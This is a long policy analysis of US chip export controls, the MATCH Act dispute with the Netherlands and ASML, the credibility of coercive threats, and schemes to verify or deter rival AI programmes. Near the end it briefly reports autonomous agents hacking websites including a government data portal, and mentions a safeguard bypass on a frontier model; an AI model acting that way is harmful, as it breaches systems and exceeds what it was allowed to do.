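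The best American argument against the bill is that it weakens the bargaining power of US negotiators. A president might want to give the Dutch another six months for a firm promise on spare parts, or trade stricter licensing for lower tariffs. A fixed test and a deadline leave less room for such deals. Semafor reported that the White House opposed all three chip bills, while conservative groups including Heritage Action pressed House leaders to pass them. The Senate bill responds to this objection by describing a diplomatic agreement, with "positive incentives", as the best path to alignment, but it only directs officials to assess such incentives and provides no money for them.

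### The case against compulsion

The Dutch government argues that each country is responsible for its own security and therefore for its own export controls. A foreign ministry spokesperson told Politico that extraterritorial measures are "unacceptable between partners", as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *America’s China Chip Crackdown Pits US Security Hawks Against Dutch Tech Giant* (2026). The argument is stronger because the Netherlands has used its own laws to restrict ASML several times. It is weaker on servicing, because Dutch law covers engineers' labour so poorly that the government would struggle to stop that work.

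The EU can point to its control list of 20 November, which tightened the rules for AI chips and some chipmaking tools with no American deadline in force. But the list omits immersion lithography machines, which matter most to the bill's sponsors, and it is unclear from the timing whether the prospect of the bill made the EU act sooner. Germany has also objected, and the bill's definition could bring its industry directly under American rules.

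European politicians also complain of a double standard. The Dutch politician Bart Groothuis said it made no sense for Washington to block European machines while letting American firms sell AI chips to China. Nvidia has since stopped selling its H200 there, which somewhat weakens the complaint, though the administration's policy still allowed such sales case by case.

ASML has the most money at stake. IO+ reported in October that the bill put up to $9 billion of its sales at risk. That figure is an upper limit because it is roughly what Chinese customers spent on all of ASML's machines in 2025, and the company expects China's share of its revenue to fall to about 20% in 2026. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that the bill would speed up China's development of competing machines. Toolmakers have said the same of earlier restrictions, and China's drive for self-sufficiency predates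 them all. The House committee's definition partly addresses his objection by listing a tool only if China cannot make a comparable one in high volume, although some tools are listed regardless of what officials conclude.

Japan would have reasons both for and against complying. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* counts Nikon and Canon among the bill's main targets, along with ASML, and Tokyo Electron has earned a larger share of its revenue in China than ASML has. China is already putting trade pressure on Japan over Taiwan. But a rule that bound every supplier would protect Japanese firms from losing customers to Dutch or American competitors, which is the usual risk of joining a ban.

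### Whether the deadline ties American hands

A deadline set in statute binds the US government more firmly than one the Commerce Department could rewrite. Officials who wanted to spare the Netherlands would have to make a certification to Congress, and members could hold them to account if it was false. The statute could also help American diplomats, who could tell the Dutch government that they would like to be flexible but Congress had left them no choice. However, the Dutch know the White House opposed the bill, and may expect the administration to look for a way out.

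Under the Senate bill, American rules apply to an ally only after officials certify that it has not matched the controls, that they have exhausted diplomacy, and that further delay would materially harm national security. An administration that was still talking to the Dutch could truthfully say it had not exhausted diplomacy and decline to certify. It would miss the 150-day deadline, but the bill attaches no consequence to that. Under the House texts, however, American rules apply unless officials certify that every ally has matched the controls, so an administration that did nothing would breach a duty to act.

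Both chambers' versions of the bill leave officials to judge whether an ally's rules have "the same practical effect" as American ones. A friendly administration could accept Dutch case-by-case licensing as equivalent if the Dutch were granting few licences. It could also impose the American rules and then approve ASML's applications to service machines, particularly if the final text only requires a licence. The deadline would therefore probably lead to an argument about equivalence, but that could still produce stricter Dutch licensing than diplomacy without a deadline.

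The Dutch government has asked the administration not to enforce the law. There is a recent precedent in the 2024 law that banned TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. President Trump repeatedly postponed enforcement after the Supreme Court upheld that law in January 2025. Compelling enforcement in court would also be difficult, because the House texts apply a provision of existing law that exempts export control decisions from the usual grounds for suing an agency.

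But ASML would gain much less from lenient enforcement than from a decision to issue no rules. If the Commerce Department issued rules extending its jurisdiction but ignored violations, a later administration could still prosecute ASML for them. In April the House committee voted 44 to 0 to let the government bring such cases for up to ten years. A cautious company would therefore probably obey the rules even if the current president had promised not to enforce them.

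### Why an ally might prefer to be overruled

A less obvious weakness of the threat is that lost sales give the Dutch government no reason to comply. If American jurisdiction works as intended, ASML loses its restricted sales whether or not the Netherlands complies. The government can keep control over its own licences by complying, or it can protect its relationship with Beijing by refusing and saying that Washington made the decision.

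Some invented numbers show how this affects the choice. Suppose the restricted sales are worth 30 to an ally, and Beijing would penalise it 15 for restricting them itself but would spare it if Washington had overruled it. Let J be the value the ally places on controlling its own exports. Complying costs it 30 + 15 = 45. Refusing costs it 30 + J if the United States enforces the rules and nothing if it does not. If enforcement is certain, the ally will comply only when J is above 15. If the chance of enforcement is 0.8, it will comply when

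0.8 × (30 + J) > 45,

which means that J must be above about 26. Lenient enforcement weakens the threat even for an ally that cares a good deal about its autonomy.

Beijing might not spare an ally that complies reluctantly. Its export ban in the Nexperia dispute hurt German and Swedish carmakers that had done nothing to provoke it, and it might also punish ASML for obeying an American order. If Beijing would impose the same penalty either way, any ally that values control over its own exports will comply once enforcement is certain. The risk of punishment helps explain Dutch statements in Beijing against the MATCH Act, which serve both to lobby Congress and to establish in advance that China should blame Washington.

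The MATCH Act resembles the failed pipeline sanctions of 1982 more than the successful pressure over Toshiba-Kongsberg, because European governments have rejected the restriction. But the United States has more leverage this time, because an ASML machine depends more on American components than the pipeline did.

### Ordering companies to disobey

The EU could respond with its blocking statute, a regulation it adopted in 1996 against American sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya. The regulation lists foreign laws and forbids European companies from obeying them. European courts may not enforce judgments based on those laws, and a company that loses money because of them can sue to recover it. The Commission could add the MATCH Act to the list if neither the European Parliament nor the member states objected.

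The statute did little to preserve trade with Iran. The EU extended it in 2018 to cover the sanctions that the United States restored after leaving the Iran nuclear deal, but the French oil company Total still pulled out of a large Iranian gas project to keep its access to American finance. ASML depends on the United States at least as much. It has American customers, and no European law can oblige Cymer to ship a laser if the United States forbids it.

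The statute also forbids companies to obey the foreign laws it lists, but it doesn't oblige them to trade, so ASML could stop servicing a Chinese factory and give commercial reasons. The EU's Court of Justice limited this option in 2021, in a case between an Iranian bank and a German telephone company. It ruled that if the evidence suggests a company ended a contract to comply with a listed law, the company must show that it had another reason. A Chinese chipmaker with a servicing contract could use that ruling against ASML in a Dutch court. ASML could then ask the Commission for permission to comply with American law, on the ground that not complying would seriously damage its interests, and the Commission would find it awkward to refuse.

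The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument fits this case fairly well, because the MATCH Act would threaten trade measures to change a member state's decision. The instrument's procedure was too slow for the Nexperia shortage, but it takes about as long as the deadlines in the bill. However, a qualified majority of member states would have to be willing to retaliate against the United States, which supplies much of Europe's defence, while Russia is at war in Ukraine.

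Neither tool is likely to preserve shipments of Dutch machines to China if the United States is determined to enforce its controls. Their value is in making the bill politically harder to sustain before the deadline, and perhaps in persuading officials to accept a generous definition of equivalence.

### What Beijing would see

If the MATCH Act passed and the administration enforced it, a cut-off of immersion machines or their servicing would no longer depend on the Dutch government alone. Suppose that in a crisis the Netherlands would stop servicing with probability 0.4 and the United States would stop it with probability 0.8. If either government could stop servicing and they decided independently, the chance of a cut-off would be 1 − (0.6 × 0.2), or 0.88. Dutch reluctance would have little effect on that figure. Chinese officials who heard Berendsen oppose the bill would learn much more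 about what the Netherlands wanted than about whether their machines would keep running.

The servicing ban has reportedly been softened to a licence requirement, which makes the bill more useful for this kind of threat. Washington could approve servicing while relations are calm and stop it in a crisis. The sponsors do not describe the requirement that way, and an administration could still refuse every licence. Resuming servicing would also require two governments to agree, which affects whether China would believe a promise of relief.

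Forcing allies to align also has drawbacks that appear more slowly. The United States relies on allied officials to inspect shipments, share intelligence and notice when a permitted buyer passes goods on. A government that regards the American rule as illegitimate can do only the legal minimum. European and Japanese toolmakers would also have a strong reason to remove American components from their machines. They could not do so quickly, and the bill defines American content very widely, but a Japanese company already makes lasers that compete with Cymer's. Each substitution would weaken American control through components, the method that works best against an unwilling ally.

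An agreement reached without compulsion would give China better evidence of the allies' own resolve. If the Dutch government chose to stop the servicing of listed factories and accepted the loss, Beijing could infer that the Dutch might go further in a crisis. Beijing would learn almost nothing about Dutch resolve, only about American resolve, from the same decision made under American orders. This difference would matter most for measures that Washington would need its allies to take voluntarily because the MATCH Act cannot compel them, such as European sanctions on Chinese banks or the closure of European ports to Chinese goods.

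## American policy reversals and the promise to lift controls

If Congress passes the MATCH Act, a cut-off of chipmaking tools will depend mainly on American decisions, and Washington has changed its mind several times about what China may buy. Since April 2025 it has restricted one AI chip and then let Nvidia sell it in return for a share of the revenue, approved sales of a much better chip, and suspended a rule against the subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies. These reversals give Beijing evidence about two parts of the compliance formula: p, the chance that harm follows a refusal, and a, the chance that China suffers the harm even if it complies.

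### Three controls that Washington relaxed

In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring a licence for the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, which stopped its sales there. The administration reversed course in July, and in August it agreed on a payment from Nvidia in return. The company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised the government 15% of Nvidia's revenue from AI chip sales in China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*.

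In December 2025, some weeks after meeting President Xi Jinping, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced its presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), shipments to China could not exceed half the quantity that American customers bought for domestic use, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips. Because TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, they entered the United States as imports on their way to China, and the government collected a 25% tariff.

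*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 11 May 2026 officials had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

Beijing then held up the deliveries itself. In November about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Chinese officials had not approved large-scale imports, though several big internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips in the quarter to 25 October. On 17 November it told investors that it had stopped shipping them, although American licensing policy had not changed. It did not give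 a reason or say whether it would resume.

The third reversal concerned the "affiliates rule", which had applied to Nexperia. The rule extends Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. The Bureau published it on 30 September 2025 and suspended it for a year from 10 November, as part of the truce that Trump and Xi had agreed in Busan, South Korea. In exchange, China suspended its restrictions on rare-earth exports, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026).

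In September 2026 the two governments extended the truce to 10 January 2027, as Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Until January 2027* (2026) recounts. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) postponed the return of the Affiliates Rule to the same date. The rule's text has not changed, and the rule will take effect again in January unless the Bureau acts, according to Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026).

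### What Beijing can learn from a reversal

Relaxing controls makes a government's promises of relief more believable only if the relief depends on what the target does. Suppose the probability that China suffers the harm is 0.6 if it refuses (p) and 0.1 if it complies (a), and China then learns that there is a 50% chance that Washington will drop the control for reasons of its own. Both probabilities halve, so the gap between them shrinks from 0.5 to 0.25. China is now more confident of escaping the harm whether it complies or refuses, so it has less reason to comply.

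The chip approvals look like this kind of relief. Their published conditions applied to Nvidia and its customers, with requirements such as testing, screening and a payment to the US Treasury, but required nothing of the Chinese government. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau, said selling the H200 under controlled conditions would strengthen American technology. An official who believes that wants the sales to go ahead whatever China does. Beijing can reasonably conclude that American companies may buy or lobby their way out of a chip control, which makes a threat to impose another one less believable.

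China's reluctance to accept the H200 is a separate problem for using chip sales as a reward. If Beijing would rather protect its own chipmakers than import the best chip Nvidia is permitted to sell it, then withholding that chip does it little harm, and H is small. The refusal could also be a bargaining position, since Chinese officials did let some of the chips in. But a government that turns away chips its companies want is unlikely to make a large concession to get them.

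The suspension of the affiliates rule is better evidence that Washington can keep a promise. Each side gave up something it could take back, and the exchange lasted a year before they renewed it. The suspension also helps to maintain the threat, because the rule returns automatically unless American officials act to extend the relief. However, Beijing won this relief by restricting rare earths, not by meeting a demand that Washington had attached to the rule, so it learned both that the United States will honour a bargain and that retaliation is a good way to get one.

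A renewal of only two months gives Chinese companies little reason to rely on the truce. Washington also introduced its restrictions on rented computing while the truce was in force, days before Trump was due to meet Xi in Shenzhen. China's Ministry of Commerce promised countermeasures, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Relief from one control had not protected China from the next, and a government that expects this has less reason to make concessions in return for relief.

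### Why power can make a promise less believable

*Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, by Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, examines why a powerful state's promises can be hard to believe. Such a state's threats are believable because it would probably win a confrontation, but the same strength lets it make further demands after the target has given way. A target that expects this may as well refuse now and keep what it has. The article proposes that strong states can compensate with a reputation for restraint, which they build by keeping their bargains and asking nothing more of those who comply.

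Cebul and colleagues tested the idea in March 2018 on 1,028 American adults, who imagined advising their government in a 2025 crisis. In the scenario, China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to the Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers, and threatened to harass American forces in the region if it refused. The researchers randomly varied which of the two countries had the stronger forces in the area, and whether China had respected an earlier agreement with Vietnam over other islands or pressed Vietnam for more.

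Respondents rated on five-point scales how likely China was to act if the United States refused (roughly p) and how likely it was to act even if the United States conceded (roughly a). They also chose how firmly to resist on a four-point scale.

| What changed | Expected harm after refusing | Expected harm after conceding | Willingness to resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| China had the stronger forces | +0.40 | +0.18 | −0.18 |
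| China had kept its bargain with Vietnam | No clear effect | −0.34 | −0.29 |

Greater power made respondents expect more harm whether they conceded or refused. The increase was larger for refusing, so on balance they became more willing to concede. A record of restraint affected their willingness to resist more than greater power did, and it did not make the threat look weaker.

The net effect of power could reverse when the target already believes the sender's threats. The median respondent thought China about as likely as not to carry out its threat, so greater power could still raise that estimate considerably. If Beijing is already fairly sure that Washington will tighten controls, a further display of American strength can raise p only slightly and may mostly raise a.

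The respondents were ordinary Americans reacting to a military threat and a single past episode. Chinese officials know much more about the United States than the respondents were told about China, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over to export controls. The random assignment still gives good evidence of the effects' direction.

### Four attempts to stop nuclear programmes

In *The Art of Coercion*, Pauly (2025) finds a similar problem in the historical record and calls it the assurance dilemma. Steps that make a threat more believable can make the promise of restraint less believable. A president who wants harsher sanctions may recruit foreign governments or ask Congress for a law, and then be unable to lift the sanctions on his own.

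Targets have several reasons to expect punishment even if they comply. The same sanctions may enforce two demands, so meeting only one brings no relief. Another government, or another part of the coercing government, may want to continue the punishment. And a target that admits to a secret programme may reveal something that provokes new demands. Pauly recommends attaching separate penalties to separate demands, controlling partners who might spoil a deal, and showing the target how much the coercing government already knows.

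The book counts 21 attempts to coerce 14 states over nuclear weapons, and finds that the target made some concession in 15 of them. This is a generous measure of success because it includes partial and temporary concessions. Pauly then uses government archives, interviews and recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings to examine what leaders in South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran believed about both the threat and the promise when they decided whether to give way.

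South Africa's leaders thought that abandoning their nuclear programme would bring no relief from sanctions, because the same sanctions also punished apartheid. The Reagan administration tried to separate the two issues, but Congress passed sweeping anti-apartheid sanctions. South Africa later dismantled its weapons, mainly because the white government did not want a Black-majority government to inherit them, so the decision was not a success for coercion.

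Iraq destroyed its weapons programme after the 1991 Gulf War but did not fully disclose it. Its leaders came to believe that the sanctions would stay whatever they did. Saddam told his advisers that they could have sanctions with inspectors or without them, and he chose the latter.

Libya gave up its nuclear programme in 2003, the year the United States invaded Iraq. Pauly finds that the invasion and Saddam's capture made Muammar Gaddafi ask for more assurance, though many people concluded that fear had persuaded him to make the deal. American and British officials kept likely opponents of a deal out of the talks. They also showed Gaddafi their intelligence on his nuclear purchases, so he knew that he would reveal little by confessing. In 2011, American and British air power helped to overthrow him.

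Iran nevertheless agreed to limit its nuclear programme in 2015, four years after Gaddafi's fall, which suggests that a broken promise to one country need not discredit every later promise to others. The Obama administration had separated the nuclear sanctions from those over missiles and foreign policy, and had secured a law that limited how far Congress could interfere with sanctions relief. The United States withdrew from the agreement in 2018.

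An earlier Iranian decision fits the argument less well. In 2003 Iran scaled back its work on a weapon because it feared an American attack, although nobody had tried to reassure it. Pauly replies that the concession was only partial, and that targets accept a greater risk of betrayal when the threatened harm is severe. The formula gives the same result, since a larger H can make up for a smaller gap between p and a. But allowing for this makes the theory harder to test, because a target that gives in without much assurance can always be described as facing a severe threat. The book's ratings of credibility as low, medium or high also depend on the author's reading of the documents.

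Unlike all four countries, China can seriously harm the United States in return. Pauly expects promises between equals to be easier to believe, since each side can punish the other for cheating. The Busan truce supports this, because Beijing could restrict rare earths again if Washington reinstated the affiliates rule early. China's ability to retaliate therefore makes American promises more believable, though it also makes American threats less believable.

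The problem of overlapping demands applies fully to China because American officials have given several justifications for the chip controls. Even if Beijing satisfied Washington on one, the others would still be reasons to keep the controls.

### Writing the controls into law

Congress may soon take some of these decisions away from the president. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI Overwatch Act by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026. As introduced, the bill would require the Commerce Department to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving certain chip exports to China, and Congress could then block the licence by passing a joint resolution (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). A president can veto such a resolution, so this version would have made approvals slower and more public but would rarely have prevented them.

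Later versions of the act went further. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, got it into the Senate's defence bill in July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). A draft circulated in November would have permanently banned sales of the most advanced chips to China, and remote access to them. By early December the aim was to block Blackwell-class chips, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months, as Eastland reported. That version also has provisions against Chinese companies renting advanced chips abroad.

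The companion Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of tracking the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad. An industry group that includes Nvidia had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible. But on 30 November, Nvidia said it would require some foreign cloud companies to use software that can report where its processors are.

As of 4 December 2026, neither bill was law. Like the MATCH Act, both were part of the defence package, which still awaited a vote in each chamber. The push for restrictions grew stronger because of a scandal, not a change in Chinese policy. The scandal concerned Huang's relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspected of passing Nvidia chips to China.

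*Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, an opinion article in The Business Times, argues that the bills would write export controls into law so that the president could no longer trade them away. This is only partly true of the AI Overwatch Act. Trump has repeatedly said that China should not have Blackwell chips, so the act would write into law a decision he has already made, and he could still bargain with the H200.

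The act would make it more certain that the United States denies China the chips it covers, but it would give China no new reason to comply, because the ban would apply however China behaved. An expiry date would not help much either, because a ban that lapses after 18 months regardless of Chinese conduct again gives China relief it does not have to earn.

A statute can still support coercion if Congress writes into it the condition for lifting the controls. The invented figures below compare three arrangements for a future control.

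| Who decides | p | a | p − a |
|---|---|---|---|
| The president alone | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Congress, with no provision for relief | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Congress, with relief once officials certify compliance | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Taking discretion away from the president makes the threat much more believable in both the second and third rows. In the second row, it also makes the promise so much less believable that the target has less reason to comply than before. The third row is the best of the three, although a is still higher than under the president because officials may be slow to certify or afraid of criticism if they do. Whether a real statute would raise or lower p − a depends on its relief clause, and Congress has often been reluctant to write a generous one. In 2017 it restricted the president's power to lift sanctions on Russia over election interference. Pauly uses this example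 to show how a sender can lose control of its own punishments.

Even without new laws, Beijing has to consider Congress when Trump offers to ease controls. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, and several of their leaders have promised to investigate the chip approvals, according to Lau and colleagues. Trump could promise to keep licensing H200s, and Congress could then forbid it.

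The Chip Security Act might make the promise to lift controls more credible, because officials who can see where chips are can allow sales under conditions and stop them if a buyer breaks those conditions. Without tracking, officials may feel safe only with a complete ban. But Chinese buyers would have to accept American monitoring, which their government might not allow.

### Lifting controls together

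When several governments have stopped supplying China, one of them can often keep the harm in place after the others are satisfied. For example, either the Netherlands or the United States could block the servicing of ASML's machines if the MATCH Act required an American licence as well as a Dutch one. In the earlier example, the Dutch would stop servicing with probability 0.4 and the Americans with probability 0.8, so China had a 0.88 chance of losing service. Suppose that, if China complies, the Dutch would allow servicing to resume with probability 0.9 and the Americans with probability 0.7. Both must agree, so the chance of resumption is 0.9 × 0.7, or 0.63, and a is 0.37.

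| Who can stop servicing | p | a | p − a |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Netherlands alone | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| The United States alone | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Either government | 0.88 | 0.37 | 0.51 |

Adding the Dutch veto to the American one hardly changes China's reason to comply, because it raises the chance of a cut-off and the chance that the cut-off continues after China complies by almost the same amount. If the Dutch were slightly less willing to resume supply, their veto would weaken China's reason to comply. The governments could avoid this by agreeing in advance on what China must do to end the cut-off and who would judge whether it had done so. They would have to publish at least part of that agreement, and their 2023 understanding shows how strongly they prefer to keep such terms private.

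European sanctions are less likely to outlast their purpose. The EU's economic sanctions on Russia lapse every six months unless every member state agrees to renew them. A target can be fairly confident that they will end, but it can also hope that one government will end them early without any concession.

Allies cannot make up for an American refusal to lift controls, as Total's withdrawal from Iran showed. A Dutch promise to resume servicing would be worth little if ASML still needed American parts and an American licence.

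### What the reversals tell allies

The United States has been asking other governments to give up sales while American companies keep theirs. The H200 approvals put Dutch and Japanese ministers in much the same position as Europeans in the 1982 pipeline dispute, except that this time the US government was also collecting a tariff on the sales.

Nvidia's decision to stop shipping does little to answer the complaint. The $2.4 billion it had earned from these chips in China was about 2% of its revenue for the quarter, a far smaller share than ASML earns there. Nvidia could also resume sales as long as the licensing policy remained.

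The Dutch learned a harsher lesson from the Nexperia dispute, because Washington suspended the affiliates rule in a bargain with Beijing that they had no part in. A government that tightens its controls alongside Washington risks being left to face China's anger if Washington relaxes its own controls first. Such a government has good reason to wait until the American position looks permanent before tightening.

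An American statute that forbids certain sales for a fixed period makes allies easier to recruit, because their governments can be more confident that American firms will not take the business their own firms give up. The statute also makes it harder to promise China relief, but this is not a problem if the policy's aim is only to deny China the chips.

American export controls have also affected allies. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic, an American AI developer, that its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, were subject to export controls. The order covered access by foreign nationals anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic then shut the models off for every customer. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as the first known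 use of export control powers on a particular frontier model.

The government was worried about a way to bypass the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use for tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities. Anthropic called the issue narrow and said it had received no detailed written justification. The department lifted the controls at the end of the month, and customers began to regain access on 1 July, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026).

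The order made no exception for countries that had matched American controls on China, so Dutch and Japanese companies lost access too, even though Washington offers exemption from its chip rules as a reward for alignment. The allies learned that a in the formula was higher than they had thought, because a government could cooperate and still lose American technology overnight. The quick reversal limited the damage, but the allies still did not know when such an order might come again.

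There is little evidence of how this affected their trust, and most of it is what officials and analysts said in the following weeks. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* reports that the EU responded by stressing digital sovereignty, meaning less dependence on foreign technology. Saif Khan, a former adviser to the US commerce secretary, expected much of the world to turn slightly more towards Chinese models that anyone can download and run, which no American order can switch off. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, said it was "too early to tell" what such decisions would mean.

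Foreign governments kept cooperating with Washington. In the same week, the State Department announced that 35 countries had signed a declaration on AI under its Pax Silica initiative. But a government can sign while funding alternatives at home. If European states build their own models and data centres, Washington will have less to withhold from them the next time it wants their help against China.

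## Threats meant to stop or slow a rival's AI programme

A target weighs the harm it expects against the value of what it must give up (V in the compliance formula). For the chip controls, V is unknown because Washington has never said what change in China's AI programme would end them. To turn the controls into a coercive threat, a coalition would first have to choose a demand that China could accept, and it would need a way to tell whether China had complied.

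### What a coalition could demand

| Demand | Could outsiders see compliance? | Cost to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Halt a training run | Yes, with access to the data centre. From outside it is hard, because the same chips can do other work | Months of delay and a visible retreat |
| Cap the size of future runs | Only by monitoring every large group of chips continuously | Grows each year, unless rivals accept the same cap |
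| Admit inspectors | Yes, at the sites the target declares | Exposure of commercial and military secrets |
| Keep AI out of certain weapons or decisions | Hardly at all, because a military can change its software after an inspection | Little to promise, possibly a lot to keep in wartime |

How much a target loses by halting a training run depends on what it expects from the run. If the new model would be only slightly better than the last one, the target loses a few months of progress. A government that expected a lasting military lead might accept almost any loss of trade to finish the run. A cap on training is easier to accept if it binds both sides, because neither falls behind the other, but the United States would then have to limit its own companies.

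A sender that cannot observe compliance will let some violations pass and punish some targets that complied. Suppose the sender acts on a suspected violation with probability 0.8, detects 60% of real violations, and wrongly suspects a compliant target 10% of the time. The probability of punishment is then 0.48 for a target that violates (p) and 0.08 for one that complies (a). If the harm from punishment (H) is 100, the target will give up anything worth less than (p − a) × H, or 40, to it. If the sender detects only 20% of violations, p falls to 0.16 and the limit falls to 8.

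By this reasoning, a promise to keep AI out of certain weapons is easy to obtain but nearly impossible to enforce by threat. Inspections are a better first demand because the state making the threat knows immediately whether its inspectors got in, and what they see makes a halt or a cap easier to enforce later.

### What outsiders can verify

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how the United States and China might check each other's compliance with such agreements. Locating chips is the easiest part. Inspectors could start counting them and installing cameras as soon as governments let them in. Chips might eventually report their own location by measuring how long signals take to reach servers around the world, but someone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake the location. The report recommends tracking chips from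 the factory onwards rather than searching for secret data centres, which may be hard to find.

Establishing what the chips are doing is much harder. A data centre could keep a register of its work, and a verifier could rerun some of that work to see whether the results matched. That would require a computing facility that both governments trusted with their secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". A simpler method is to limit the connections between chips. A group of 128 chips could have fast links to each other and a slow link to the outside. The slow link would be enough to answer users' questions but not to exchange the data that a large training run requires. Inspectors could check the links without reading any code.

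Distributed training, which spreads one run over several sites, makes a cap harder to verify. A government trying to evade the cap might combine many groups of about 5,000 chips, so inspectors might have to visit fairly small data centres too. Interviewing staff and protecting whistleblowers would help, and neither requires new technology.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 technical mechanisms by how close they are to use and found that the ones treaties need most are the least developed. Software can already identify AI training from power use, network traffic and similar measurements, with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. But that result comes from cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested the method on operators who disguise their work. Meters built into chips would be more direct, but Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip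 firms would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. If work began now, enough chips would have meters between 2032 and 2034.

These meters would cover only chips whose makers agreed to include them. Alibaba's chief executive says the company is training its next flagship model on chips it designed itself, and DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei's, according to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*. The United States could require meters in Nvidia's chips, but it would need Beijing's consent to have them in Huawei's. As Scher and Thiergart point out, export controls keep advanced chips in fewer countries, which reduces the number of governments that must take part in verification. But the controls also give Chinese developers a reason to use chips that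 foreign manufacturers have no record of.

### Deterrence by sabotage

A state could threaten to sabotage a rival's AI programme as well as to restrict its trade. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states use the threat of sabotage to deter each other from a bid for AI dominance. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI and is now Meta's chief AI officer. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

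Hendrycks and colleagues start their argument from superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. A state that controlled such a system could dominate its rivals, and a state that lost control of it could endanger everyone, so rivals would have reason to stop the project in either case. They could begin with espionage and move on to covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run or making chips fail more often. They could then escalate to open cyberattacks on data centres and power plants, then physical strikes, and finally wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues believe that AI powers are already in this situation, because a large data centre is hard to hide or defend. Building one underground could take three to five times as long.

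The threat of sabotage needs no coalition, since any one capable rival could carry it out. But it has a weakness that the compliance formula helps to show. Sabotage takes away the project, and complying with the demand means giving up the same project. If the project is worth V and sabotage also costs the target K in wasted money and other damage, refusing costs it p × (V + K) on average. Assuming that a target which complies is left alone, it will do so only if

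p × (V + K) > V.

If a rival sees an 80% chance that an attack will be carried out and succeed, the threat deters it only if the damage beyond the AI project itself would be worth more than a quarter of the project's value. At 95%, anything above a nineteenth is enough. Quiet cyberattacks do little damage beyond the project, so they deter only a target that is almost sure they will succeed. Bombing a data centre does much more, but a state will be more reluctant to do it, which makes the attack less likely. Sabotage that fails to deter a rival may still stop or slow its project.

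One objection is that a state may not notice a rival's dangerous project in time. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that spying on AI companies is fairly easy, and that the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections. Both answers are weaker for a secret project spread over many small sites, which Scher and Thiergart consider difficult to detect. Inspections could also help answer a second objection, that saboteurs might hit data centres that only run ordinary consumer services.

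The danger of escalation is harder to address. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to explain in advance which acts belong to which stage of escalation, and to build data centres far from cities. But the stages are useful only if the victim knows what has happened. In 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that its autonomous agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, said that if agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it was unclear how either government could show the other that the attack was not deliberate. Conversely, engineers may not be able to tell covert sabotage from an ordinary fault, and a target that never learns why its training run failed may start another.

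Hendrycks and colleagues treat chip controls as a separate part of the strategy, meant to keep advanced chips away from terrorists and small pariah states, which they do not expect the threat of sabotage to restrain. They do not propose threatening to cut off China's chip supply to make it halt a project. Their reasoning suggests a danger in the American policy of keeping the largest possible lead. They argue that superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI. If so, controls that put China at such a disadvantage also give it more reason to sabotage American projects.

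### Chips as a reward for accepting limits

A government can also offer chips in return for restraint. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A country could import the most advanced chips only if an international agency had certified how it regulated its most powerful AI systems. Its companies might have to report large training runs in advance, protect their models from theft and share the results of safety tests. The agreement would set out what a country must do to get chips, which the controls of October 2022 did not.

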